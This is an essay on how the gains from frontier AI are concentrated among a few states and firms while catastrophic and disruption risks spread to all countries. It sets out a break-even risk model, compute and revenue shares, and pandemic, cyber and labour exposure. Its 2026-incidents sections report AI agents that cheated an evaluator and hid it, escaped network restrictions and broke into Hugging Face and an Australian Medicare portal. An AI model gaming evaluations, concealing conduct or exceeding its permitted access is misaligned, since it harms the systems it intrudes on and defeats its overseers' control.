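# Unequal gains from AI and shared catastrophic risk among states

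## The claim and the terms it uses

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Those companies, their investors and the states that tax them collect much of the income, along with any military or diplomatic advantage from having the technology first. The harm, however, could reach every country. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Business Standard's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, told the same session that humans could lose control of the future to AI. Many developing and small states object to sharing the danger while others collect much of the gain. They often borrow their language from the climate negotiations, where low-emitting countries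 have long demanded money and influence from high-emitting ones.

A government might object as follows. Foreign companies are building systems that their own chief executives describe as a possible danger to humanity. If the worst happens, our people die along with theirs. If it does not, most of the money and power will go to the countries where the companies are based, and we will pay to use the product. Nobody asked us whether the risk was worth taking, and we cannot stop it. We want a fair share of the gains, compensation if things go wrong, or slower development, and in any case we want a say in choosing among these.

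### Frontier AI and the two kinds of risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development at a given time. The definition includes models in development because a model can affect people who have no access to it. GeekWire (2026) reported that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from broad release over cybersecurity concerns. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was still evaluating AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

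Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Disruption risk is the chance of serious but lesser harm, such as large cyberattacks, job losses or the failure of critical services. The Hugging Face breach was a disruption. Its bearing on catastrophe is indirect and is best explained in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly set up the Panel, a body of 40 experts, in 2025. One of its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system rather than a laboratory. The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people have no dependable way to steer, restrict or shut down an autonomous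 AI system. This is a lower bar than catastrophe because it sets no minimum duration or damage. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

The two kinds of risk can be distributed very differently among states. Extinction would affect every population equally, but a cyberattack probably does more damage where hospitals and power grids have weaker defences. A country with weak defences could therefore suffer more disruption per person than the country whose company built the model.

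### Gains, harms and groups of states

Benefit capture is the share of AI's economic and strategic gains that a state, its firms and its residents receive. It includes profits, wages and tax revenue, military advantage, and the value that people get from using AI at work or in a clinic. Access alone is a poor measure of it. According to 24tv.ua's *ООН призывает изменить направление развития ИИ*, the Panel warned in its preliminary report that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may obtain AI but lose practical control over its standards, safety mechanisms and fit with local needs. A state's ability to collect tax also depends on who controls compute, the specialised chips and data centres that AI models need. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the terms "Compute North" for the few rich countries with priority access to the chips and legal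 authority over them, and "Compute South" for those that must rent compute. A country in the Compute South may have millions of users but no large AI company to tax.

Risk bearing is the expected harm from AI to a state's population, whoever causes it. A country with no AI industry can therefore have high risk bearing. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so the measure also includes harms that are close to certain, such as those from the emissions, water use and mineral extraction behind AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said these fall disproportionately on low-income countries, GeekWire reported.

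The Global South is a political grouping of the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Its members hold different positions in the AI economy. China often negotiates alongside the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, yet according to the Panel's preliminary report, it and the United States dominate the most powerful models. The UN's Forum of Small States usually counts a state as small if it has fewer than about ten million people. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with roughly 50,000 people, is both small and in the Global South. Arguments that apply to it may not apply to Singapore, which is small and rich, or to India, which is in the Global South but has more than a billion people.

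### Three complaints

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said as he closed the September 2026 General Assembly debate that many delegations had asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Speakers often combine such questions, which contain at least three complaints: a state's share of the gains is too small, its share of the risk is too large, and it has no say. A state can have one complaint without the others. For example, a rich country whose public pension fund owns AI shares but which has no influence over safety rules can make only the third.

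The complaint about unequal gains does not depend on AI being dangerous. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They base this claim on human rights, beneficence, the luck of birth, the shared history of knowledge and the injustice of global economic institutions. They distinguish it from a right to a say over the technology and from a demand for measures to control its risks, though they think both are probably justified too. One of their examples is the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of barber-surgeons kept secret for more than three generations to protect its business. Women who died in childbirth for want of forceps missed a benefit they could have had, but unlike frontier AI, the invention itself put them in no danger.

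"Too large a share of the risk" can mean two things. It can mean that a country would suffer more harm per head than others, which is plausible for some disruptions but cannot be true of extinction. It can also mean that the country's risk is too large relative to what it gains or to its part in creating the danger. Small islands make the argument about responsibility when they discuss climate change. SKN Pulse's *Saint Kitts and Nevis Calls for Climate Justice and Fairer Financing* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hanley, acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, told the General Assembly that "those who contributed least must not pay the greatest price". On AI, he focused instead on asking for computing power, data, skills, investment and a voice, according to SKN Pulse's *The Next Great Divide Must Not Be Digital* (2026).

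Voice means the ability to influence a decision, not just to be present when others make it. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was asking for this when she said that developing countries should not be "the mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had little part in shaping. Seven of the Scientific Panel's 40 members come from Africa, but these seats don't guarantee voice because the Panel's mandate is to assess the science, not to prescribe policy, as CADE, a digital-policy project, noted. According to the Panel, most countries, including many developed ones, lack the technical skill to evaluate the most powerful models or participate fully in making rules for them.

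Answering one complaint can leave the others unresolved. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States wanted its "allies and partners" to share in the benefits of AI, and in the same remarks he rejected any new global governance structure to constrain it. He offered some states a share of the gains but refused the demand for a say in how AI is governed.

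Researchers also merge the complaints. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 international experts, has a single risk category called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Such a category is reasonable in that concentrated wealth can do political harm. But if a small share of the gains counts as a risk, any comparison of a country's gains with its risks counts the same thing twice. It is cleaner to put unequal gains under benefit capture and keep risk bearing for harm. The comparison itself is fairly recent. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, observed that people debating AI usually ask how to reap the benefits while limiting the risks, and less often who will win and who will lose.

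### The break-even probability

A simple model shows how gains and risk combine for a single state. Suppose that frontier AI produces a world gain B if things go well, and that the state receives a share s of it. With probability p there is a catastrophe instead, in which the state gains nothing and loses L. Its expected gain is (1 − p)sB and its expected loss is pL. The state comes out ahead on balance only if the gain exceeds the loss, which rearranges to:

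**p < sB / (sB + L)**

The right-hand side is the state's break-even probability. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose B is 100 units and a world catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units, divided among states in proportion to population.

| | Share of people | Share of gains | Gain if things go well | Loss in a catastrophe | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 4% | 40% | 40 | 40 | 50% |
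| State B | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 10 | about 2% |
| Whole world | 100% | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | about 9% |

State A should accept almost a 50% risk of catastrophe, while State B should object to any risk much above 2%. Both are reasoning correctly from their own interests, and they can disagree about whether to build the technology even if they agree on every fact about it.

A state's break-even point depends on its share of the gains divided by its share of the people, which is 10 for State A and 0.2 for State B. Doubling both a state's population and its share of the gains leaves the break-even point unchanged, so population size alone does not explain the difference between the two states. A small state with a rich AI industry would reason like State A.

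At p = 5%, the world's expected gain is 45 units and State A's is 36, while State B has an expected loss of about 0.3. Raising State B's share of the gains from 0.2% to a little over 0.5% would let it break even and so answer its objection. At p = 10%, the world has an expected loss of 10 units, although State A still has an expected gain of 32. No division of the gains would then let every state break even, because the world's expected losses exceed its expected gains. Within the model, sharing the gains can meet the objection only if p is low enough, and above that level the only remedy is to lower p.

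There is no agreed value for p. US President Donald Trump has called AI risks a "hoax". Jacob Coxon, who used to work at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the people building AI think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026), several members of the Scientific Panel objected to such language, and Bengio separated what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. Without an agreed p, we can't use the formula to determine whether a given state gains or loses, but we can use it to calculate how high p would have to be before the state ought to object.

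### What the model leaves out

Accounting for unequal wealth could change the result more than correcting any other omission. The example spreads the loss by population, so a life in State B counts for as much as a life in State A. If the loss were instead spread by wealth, with State A holding 25% of the world's wealth and State B 0.1%, State A's break-even point would fall to about 14% and State B's would rise to about 17%, so the poorer state would accept a higher risk. Counting lives seems right for mass death, but counting wealth may be more accurate for a financial crash or a wave of cyberattacks, so the choice of measure matters when applying the two-state example to disruption. Poverty also changes the value of the gains. If one unit does five times as much good in State B as it does on average, State B breaks even at about 9%.

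Counting future generations lowers the risk that each state would accept. Human extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, so 1,000 units may be far too small a figure for the loss. If the world loss is 100,000 units, still spread by population, State A breaks even at a risk of about 1% and State B at about 0.02%. State A would no longer accept a coin-toss, although the two states remain just as unequal.

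A government might hold that no sum could make up for the end of its people. In that case L has no finite value, and the break-even probability is zero, for State A as well. Someone who takes this view has a reason to oppose the gamble whoever gains from it, so the unequal division of gains does not affect the argument about whether to proceed.

The model also assumes that a state gains from AI if there is no catastrophe. If AI displaces more income in a country than it brings in, that country's net gain is negative even without a catastrophe, so no value of p is low enough to make the risk worthwhile.

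Finally, the formula takes p as given, although State A can lower it by regulating its own companies. State B has no such companies to regulate, and a payment large enough for it to break even would not change that.

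## Which states and firms capture the gains from AI

In the break-even model, a state's share of AI's gains strongly affects how much risk it should accept. National accounts don't report this share, so the nearest substitute is to look at who gets paid in each layer of the industry, from chips through data centres and models to applications. The United States leads in most layers. China's position varies widely by layer, and Taiwan earns more than the usual talk of two AI superpowers suggests.

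### Chips

At some steps in making AI chips, a single company has 80% or more of the world market. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), ASML in the Netherlands dominates the market for machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States dominates the design of AI chips. These companies therefore receive part of the price of a new data centre almost anywhere in the world.

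China has no chip company in a comparable position. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research institute that tracks AI computing, puts Huawei's 2026 output, measured in computing capacity, at less than 4% of Nvidia's. This share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

By a broader measure, the hardware income is spread over much of Asia. The insurer Allianz Trade counted $3.8 trillion of exports of "AI-enabling goods" in 2025, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Asia accounted for 65%, with China at 18% and Taiwan at 12%, and Malaysia was among the ten largest exporters. The category was already worth $1.9 trillion in 2014, so much of it has little to do with frontier AI. Export figures also include the cost of imported parts, so they overstate what an assembling country keeps. Even so, Malaysia's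 place on the list suggests that a developing country can earn money from the AI boom without a frontier developer.

### Data centres

The widely quoted claim that the United States and China hold 90% of the world's frontier compute is based on data from Epoch AI. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in the United States and 15% in China. It estimates that this dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity, though it believed the distribution was broadly representative, and it has since retired the dataset. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the 90% figure to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, but CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* took it from Epoch AI. CNAS did not measure it, and the method note for its own index of government-backed AI projects, the *Sovereign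 AI Index* (2026), excludes American and Chinese projects.

A newer Epoch AI estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production data, puts the two countries' combined share at about 82%. The table compares it with the older figure and with the Scientific Panel's count of notable models.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
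| AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 55% (59 models) | 33% (35) | 12% (13) | United Nations |

China's share of compute is the least certain number here. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat verified Chinese figures as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

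Measuring data centres' capacity is more informative than counting them. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk, a news site that reported on Stanford's AI Index. Such counts give equal weight to Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, although Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's.

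A data centre's location determines which government can regulate it, but its owner gets the profits. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of the compute in the "everyone else" column may therefore belong to American companies. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do.

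The companies that develop the best-known models often rent the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists OpenAI as probably the largest user of AI chips among five leading American developers in December 2025, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A large part of what their customers pay therefore goes to the owners of the data centres.

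### Models and applications

China is much closer to the United States in its number of notable models than in compute, but this count gives minor and major releases the same weight, so it is a poor measure of which country is ahead. According to press accounts of the CNAS index, the two countries produce all fifty top-ranked models. The current edition credits them with "virtually all" of the top-ranked models, which still leaves very few from other countries. It bases this on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers.

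Revenue is more lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Bloomberg put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI's at $40 billion in August, according to the asset manager Evli. These figures are unaudited, and each is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve rather than a full year's actual revenue. Epoch AI also points out that when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI only its own cut, so the comparison overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. In June, the research firm Exponential View estimated the whole generative AI industry's revenue at around $175 billion a year.

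Chinese models have many more users than this revenue suggests. Evli reports that their share on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many models, rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so people can run them without paying the developer. China may therefore be giving users elsewhere a good deal of value that revenue doesn't measure.

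Applications need less capital than frontier models, so they probably give a country without much compute its best chance of earning something. A start-up in Nairobi that sells a farming assistant built on an American model keeps the margin but still has to pay the model's owner for every question a farmer asks. According to the United Nations Panel, concentration in chips, cloud services and frontier training generates rents (income from market power rather than from better work) that even firms outside the AI industry must pay. Application income can also leave the country where the users live. Nineteen of the 23 highest-earning Chinese AI applications made most of their revenue abroad, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, though the underlying revenue estimates rely partly on website traffic.

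AI developers can have large revenue and still lose money. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compared spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. All three spent two to three times what they took in, and compute cost them more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. At that stage investors were paying for much of the service, and cloud companies and chipmakers were collecting the money. Customers, including those in poor countries, were buying AI for less than it cost to provide. They benefit from this only as long as investors are willing to cover the losses.

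### How the income reaches a state

Money from AI reaches a country as profits, wages, tax revenue and returns on shares. Wages go mostly to places where companies employ engineers and build data centres. Profits belong to shareholders, who may live anywhere, so a pension fund in a country without an AI industry can own part of Nvidia or TSMC. Any state with savings can gain this way, but rich states have an advantage because they have more to invest.

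Tax revenue is harder to trace. *Position* explains that an AI company can transfer its main assets, software and other intellectual property, to an affiliate in a low-tax jurisdiction. The customers' country then collects little tax, and the company's home country may also collect less than expected for a business of its size. Part of the gain goes to a state that neither built the model nor uses it much. Some researchers propose taxing AI where people use it.

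A country that only buys AI services has no large developer to tax, few highly paid AI jobs and probably few shares in AI companies. It does get to use the services, and its businesses may become more profitable, which would give the government more profit to tax. Whether the country gains overall depends on what happens to the people whose work AI replaces.

Suppose a firm in such a country pays $100 for a foreign AI service to do work that used to cost it $300 in local wages. The firm's profit rises by $200, while its former staff lose $300. Until they find other work, the country is worse off by the $100 that went abroad. If they find work that produces $300, the country is $200 better off. Until then, the government loses the tax on $300 of wages and gains the tax on $200 of profit. The United Nations Panel raises the same concern about tax revenue in countries that rely on taxing labour,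 if AI shifts production towards capital owned by a few firms and countries.

### Firms and residents

A state can capture a large share of the gains from AI while most of its residents receive little. The United Nations Panel cites studies finding that, in the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel takes the difference as evidence that institutions matter as well as the technology. Two countries aren't enough to show which institutions are responsible, and the American figure covers a narrow group of workers.

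The Panel also cites a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. Such a country would be very rich overall, but most of its people would depend for income on owning shares or on the government's willingness to tax those who do.

In the break-even model, State A as a whole could accept a risk of almost 50%, but a resident who owns no shares and loses a job to AI has a break-even point much closer to State B's. The complaint about an unequal bargain therefore applies within rich countries too, and a government that weighs the gamble by its companies' profits leaves out many of its own citizens.

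### Access without control

The remaining gain, strategic advantage, goes to governments rather than households. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The order was clumsy because Americans lost access too, but a state that only buys AI models could not have issued a similar order.

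The United Nations Panel describes the AI divide as unequal influence over how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it. It says countries without their own AI infrastructure or the capacity to test models risk losing the chance to develop key technologies with others, shape standards and keep their skilled people. Even the governments of states that produce AI have limited control over it. Private companies made 91% of the notable models of 2025, and they decide on training data, safeguards and release conditions.

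One way to describe this dependence is to distinguish the Compute North, which controls the chips, from the Compute South, which rents them. *Position* takes this distinction from 2024 work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues. It is useful for analysing tax, because a government can readily tax and regulate computers in its own territory. It is less useful for analysing control, because *Position* places France and the United Arab Emirates in the Compute North even though both governments still need foreign chips.

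Many governments are trying to reduce this dependence through what they call sovereign AI, meaning publicly backed domestic data centres, models or datasets. CNAS (2026) counted 67 countries and the European Union with at least one such project by mid-2026, up from 16 governments in 2023. Two-fifths of the countries had only one. Spending is very uneven. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, although the totals mix announced plans with money already spent. The University of Cape Town's shared computing project for African universities has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion, roughly 800 times as much.

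These projects also send money back to the United States. About half of the infrastructure and model projects that CNAS tracks disclose an American partner, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. A country that buys a data centre owns computing capacity it would otherwise rent and keeps some jobs and data at home, but much of the purchase price still goes abroad.

Open-weight models offer a cheaper kind of independence. The United Nations Panel points out that a government can run one on its own machines, sensitive data can stay in the country, and the developer cannot revoke access. Of the 25 sovereign model projects that disclose which existing model they build on, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Those countries control their copies of Llama, but not whether Meta releases the next version.

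### What developing countries supply

Developing countries also provide labour, minerals and data to the industry. The best-known evidence on pay for labelling (marking examples so that a model can learn from them) is a *Time* magazine investigation of January 2023. It reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour under contracts worth about $200,000 in total. One set of contracts cannot represent the whole trade, but it does show that workers can receive less than a sixth of what an AI company pays for their labour. Counting what AI companies spend in a country would therefore overstate what its residents earn.

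A country's mineral exports are a poor measure of how much it contributes to AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines well over half of the world's cobalt, but most cobalt goes into batteries, and data centres account for only a small part of the demand. The United Nations Panel expects AI to increase pressure on critical minerals and thinks the geopolitics of their supply has received too little study. It doesn't estimate how much of any mineral AI uses, and that estimate is needed to work out what share of AI's revenue a mining country might claim.

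Data may be the hardest of these inputs to value. Companies train models on huge quantities of text and images, usually without paying the people who made them. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, and their use can give developers more material. AI development reflects only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, according to the Panel. Writers in English, Spanish or Portuguese, including many in developing countries, have probably contributed a great deal without payment. Speakers of languages with little text online have contributed much less, and the models serve them worse. Paying countries in proportion to the data they supplied would therefore give the least to people whom AI already serves poorly.

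## Which states bear the risk of AI catastrophe and disruption

Disaster planners usually divide risk into hazard, exposure and capacity to cope. Hazard is the likelihood and severity of a harmful event. Exposure is the number of people and the value of the property it could affect. Capacity to cope is a society's ability to limit the damage and recover. A strong earthquake under an empty desert is a large hazard with no exposure. An earthquake under a city kills fewer people if the buildings are sturdy and the hospitals work.

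For a country without AI developers, the hazard depends mostly on decisions by foreign companies and their governments. Exposure and the capacity to cope depend more on the country itself, and poverty tends to lower both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of a severe international cyberattack in a given year. In a rich state, 80% of people rely on online services, and the attack would seriously harm 10% of them. In a poor state, only 30% rely on such services, but the attack would seriously harm 40% of them because there are few backups or specialists. A resident's annual chance of serious harm is then 0.16% in the rich state and 0.24% in the poor one. If the attack harmed only 20% of the poor state's users, the chance there would fall to 0.12%. With real numbers too, which state's residents face the greater risk would depend on how much worse the poor state copes.

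Human extinction caused by AI would affect every state, and none could cope with it. More than four-fifths of the dead would be in developing countries, but only because most people live there.

### Engineered pandemics

An AI model could help someone design or produce a dangerous pathogen. Travellers would then carry the disease abroad, including to countries where nobody had used the model. When France brought frontier AI to the Security Council in September 2026, it argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in biology, chemistry and cyber operations, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

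Being small and remote can help a state keep out a pandemic. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and recorded no deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Neither had hospitals that could have treated an epidemic, so the difference was almost entirely due to exposure. But closing the border is expensive for an island that depends on tourism and imported food, and it works only if the warning comes in time.

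Covid-19 gives mixed evidence on whether poorer countries fare worse once a disease arrives. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) in 2020 and 2021. Lower-middle-income countries had 53% of these deaths and a little over 40% of the world's people. Low-income countries had only 4% of the deaths and about 9% of the people, probably largely because their populations are young, though their death records are also unreliable. A pathogen that killed the young as readily as the old would remove that advantage, and shortages of hospital beds, oxygen and early vaccine supplies would then matter more. The poorest states are probably in more danger from an engineered pandemic than their Covid figures suggest, unless they are remote and close their borders early.

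### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack can reach a country directly or through a foreign supplier whose software its banks and hospitals use. Poor countries have some protection because they have fewer valuable targets, and a criminal gang gains little from a ministry that can't pay a ransom. AI may weaken this protection by making attacks cheap enough to be worth trying on poorer victims.

Small states are also vulnerable to cyberattacks. In November 2022, an attack disabled the government email and websites of Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 300,000 people, for about a month. Civil servants went back to pen and paper, which was possible partly because the country was not very dependent on computers. A state would be worse off if it had moved its services online faster than it had hired people to protect them, or if it had a single main hospital and nowhere else to send patients when that hospital's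 systems failed.

Foreign cloud services can reduce or increase the risk. A large cloud company can usually protect a ministry's data better than a small state's own staff can. But a fault at that company can affect many countries at once, and a foreign government can cut off access, as Anthropic's customers in allied countries learned from the American licensing order of June 2026. The least digitised states may bear less cyber risk than rich ones, while digitised but poorly defended states probably bear more.

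### The 2026 incidents

The hazard became easier to study in 2026. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests, sent messages between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents had attacked it.

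The damage was limited. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a small set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models. Both companies are American, so the attack is better evidence that harm can spread between organisations than between countries. But people worldwide download models from Hugging Face, and tampering with those files could have harmed users in many countries. Booth pointed out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

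In June, an OpenAI agent entered a foreign government's system while working on a research task about medical spending that OpenAI had given it. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the following timeline from government emails and text messages tabled in parliament that November.

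| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Security staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
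| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI may have taken almost twice as long to find the breach as to report it. If immediate notice had been required, Australia would therefore have learned of the breach about a month sooner, but most of the delay would have remained. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI had already become faster at reporting, and notified the New South Wales government of a separate hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

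Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's contacts with three other government sites appeared to have been normal and to have involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Even so, the response required considerable capacity. Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre and staff who test systems by trying to break into them, and it had help from the national signals intelligence agency. It still took five days after OpenAI's email to confirm the vulnerability. A small state without such staff could have taken much longer, and might also have had more trouble getting a senior executive to come and apologise.

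Most of the known victims of OpenAI's rogue agents are in rich countries. OpenAI notified dozens of organisations in several countries that they might have been affected, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*. The government bodies named in the article are the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Census Bureau and Department of Education. OpenAI withheld other names because the organisations asked for confidentiality. Independent researchers found previously undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico, according to Nolan (2026), *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more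 rogue AI incidents*.

This pattern is poor evidence that developing countries are safer. In several of these cases the agents were looking for official information, and the United States and Australia publish a lot of it online in English. Organisations with good security logs are also more likely to notice or confirm an intrusion. Agents working on different tasks could have quite different victims, and some of the unnamed organisations may be in poorer countries.

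### Loss of control short of extinction

The Scientific Panel treated the Hugging Face attack as a warning about misalignment, in which a capable system consistently works towards a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's brief, which explains that greater competence usually reduces errors caused by a lack of knowledge but can make a misaligned system worse, because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. In this case, the brief says, the agents' unassigned goal was to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence, and escaping to the internet was a step towards it.

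The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts, as the default interpretation of the incident, that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and draws attention away from corporate liability. They are right that better isolation might have prevented the breach, but poor isolation explains only how the agents got out, and the Panel is also asking why they tried. A foreign government's exposure is much the same on either account, because it depends on training and security practices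 that the government doesn't regulate. The difference matters more when the government seeks compensation, which is easier to claim for negligence than for a failure nobody knew how to prevent.

Agents that escaped human control for longer could reach a country by copying themselves to servers there, or by attacking systems that its banks and utilities use. Poor countries have fewer powerful servers for such agents to use, but also fewer people who could find and disconnect the agents. These countries can't switch off a model at its source if it runs in a foreign data centre. According to the brief, no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, so even a well-equipped government would depend on others for warnings.

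States may also find it harder to know whom to ask for help. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as its own agents. An attack could then come from anyone with enough hardware to run such a model.

If people permanently lost control of AI everywhere, the harm would be spread across countries almost as evenly as in extinction. Bengio seems to have meant something like this when he told the Security Council that AI was a threat "that does not respect the borders we defend", as quoted in The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A temporary or local loss of control would be more like a severe cyberattack, and the harm to each state would depend heavily on the quality of its defences.

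### Labour shocks

A country can lose jobs to AI without using much of it. If an insurer in Manchester replaces its call centre in Manila with an AI service, the Philippines loses the wages even though nobody there bought the service.

The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries, counting jobs that AI might assist as well as those it might replace. The poorest countries are the least exposed on this measure because software can't easily take over farm work or running a market stall. But they are also the least able to cope, since few of them pay unemployment benefits to most workers. When the United Nations released the Panel's preliminary report, Amandeep Singh Gill said that AI can displace workers where institutions, skills and data are lacking.

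The worst-placed countries may be middle-income ones that sell office work to foreign clients. They are exposed to AI disruption in much the same way as rich countries, but they have weaker safety nets and less tax revenue from AI companies to pay for better ones.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe

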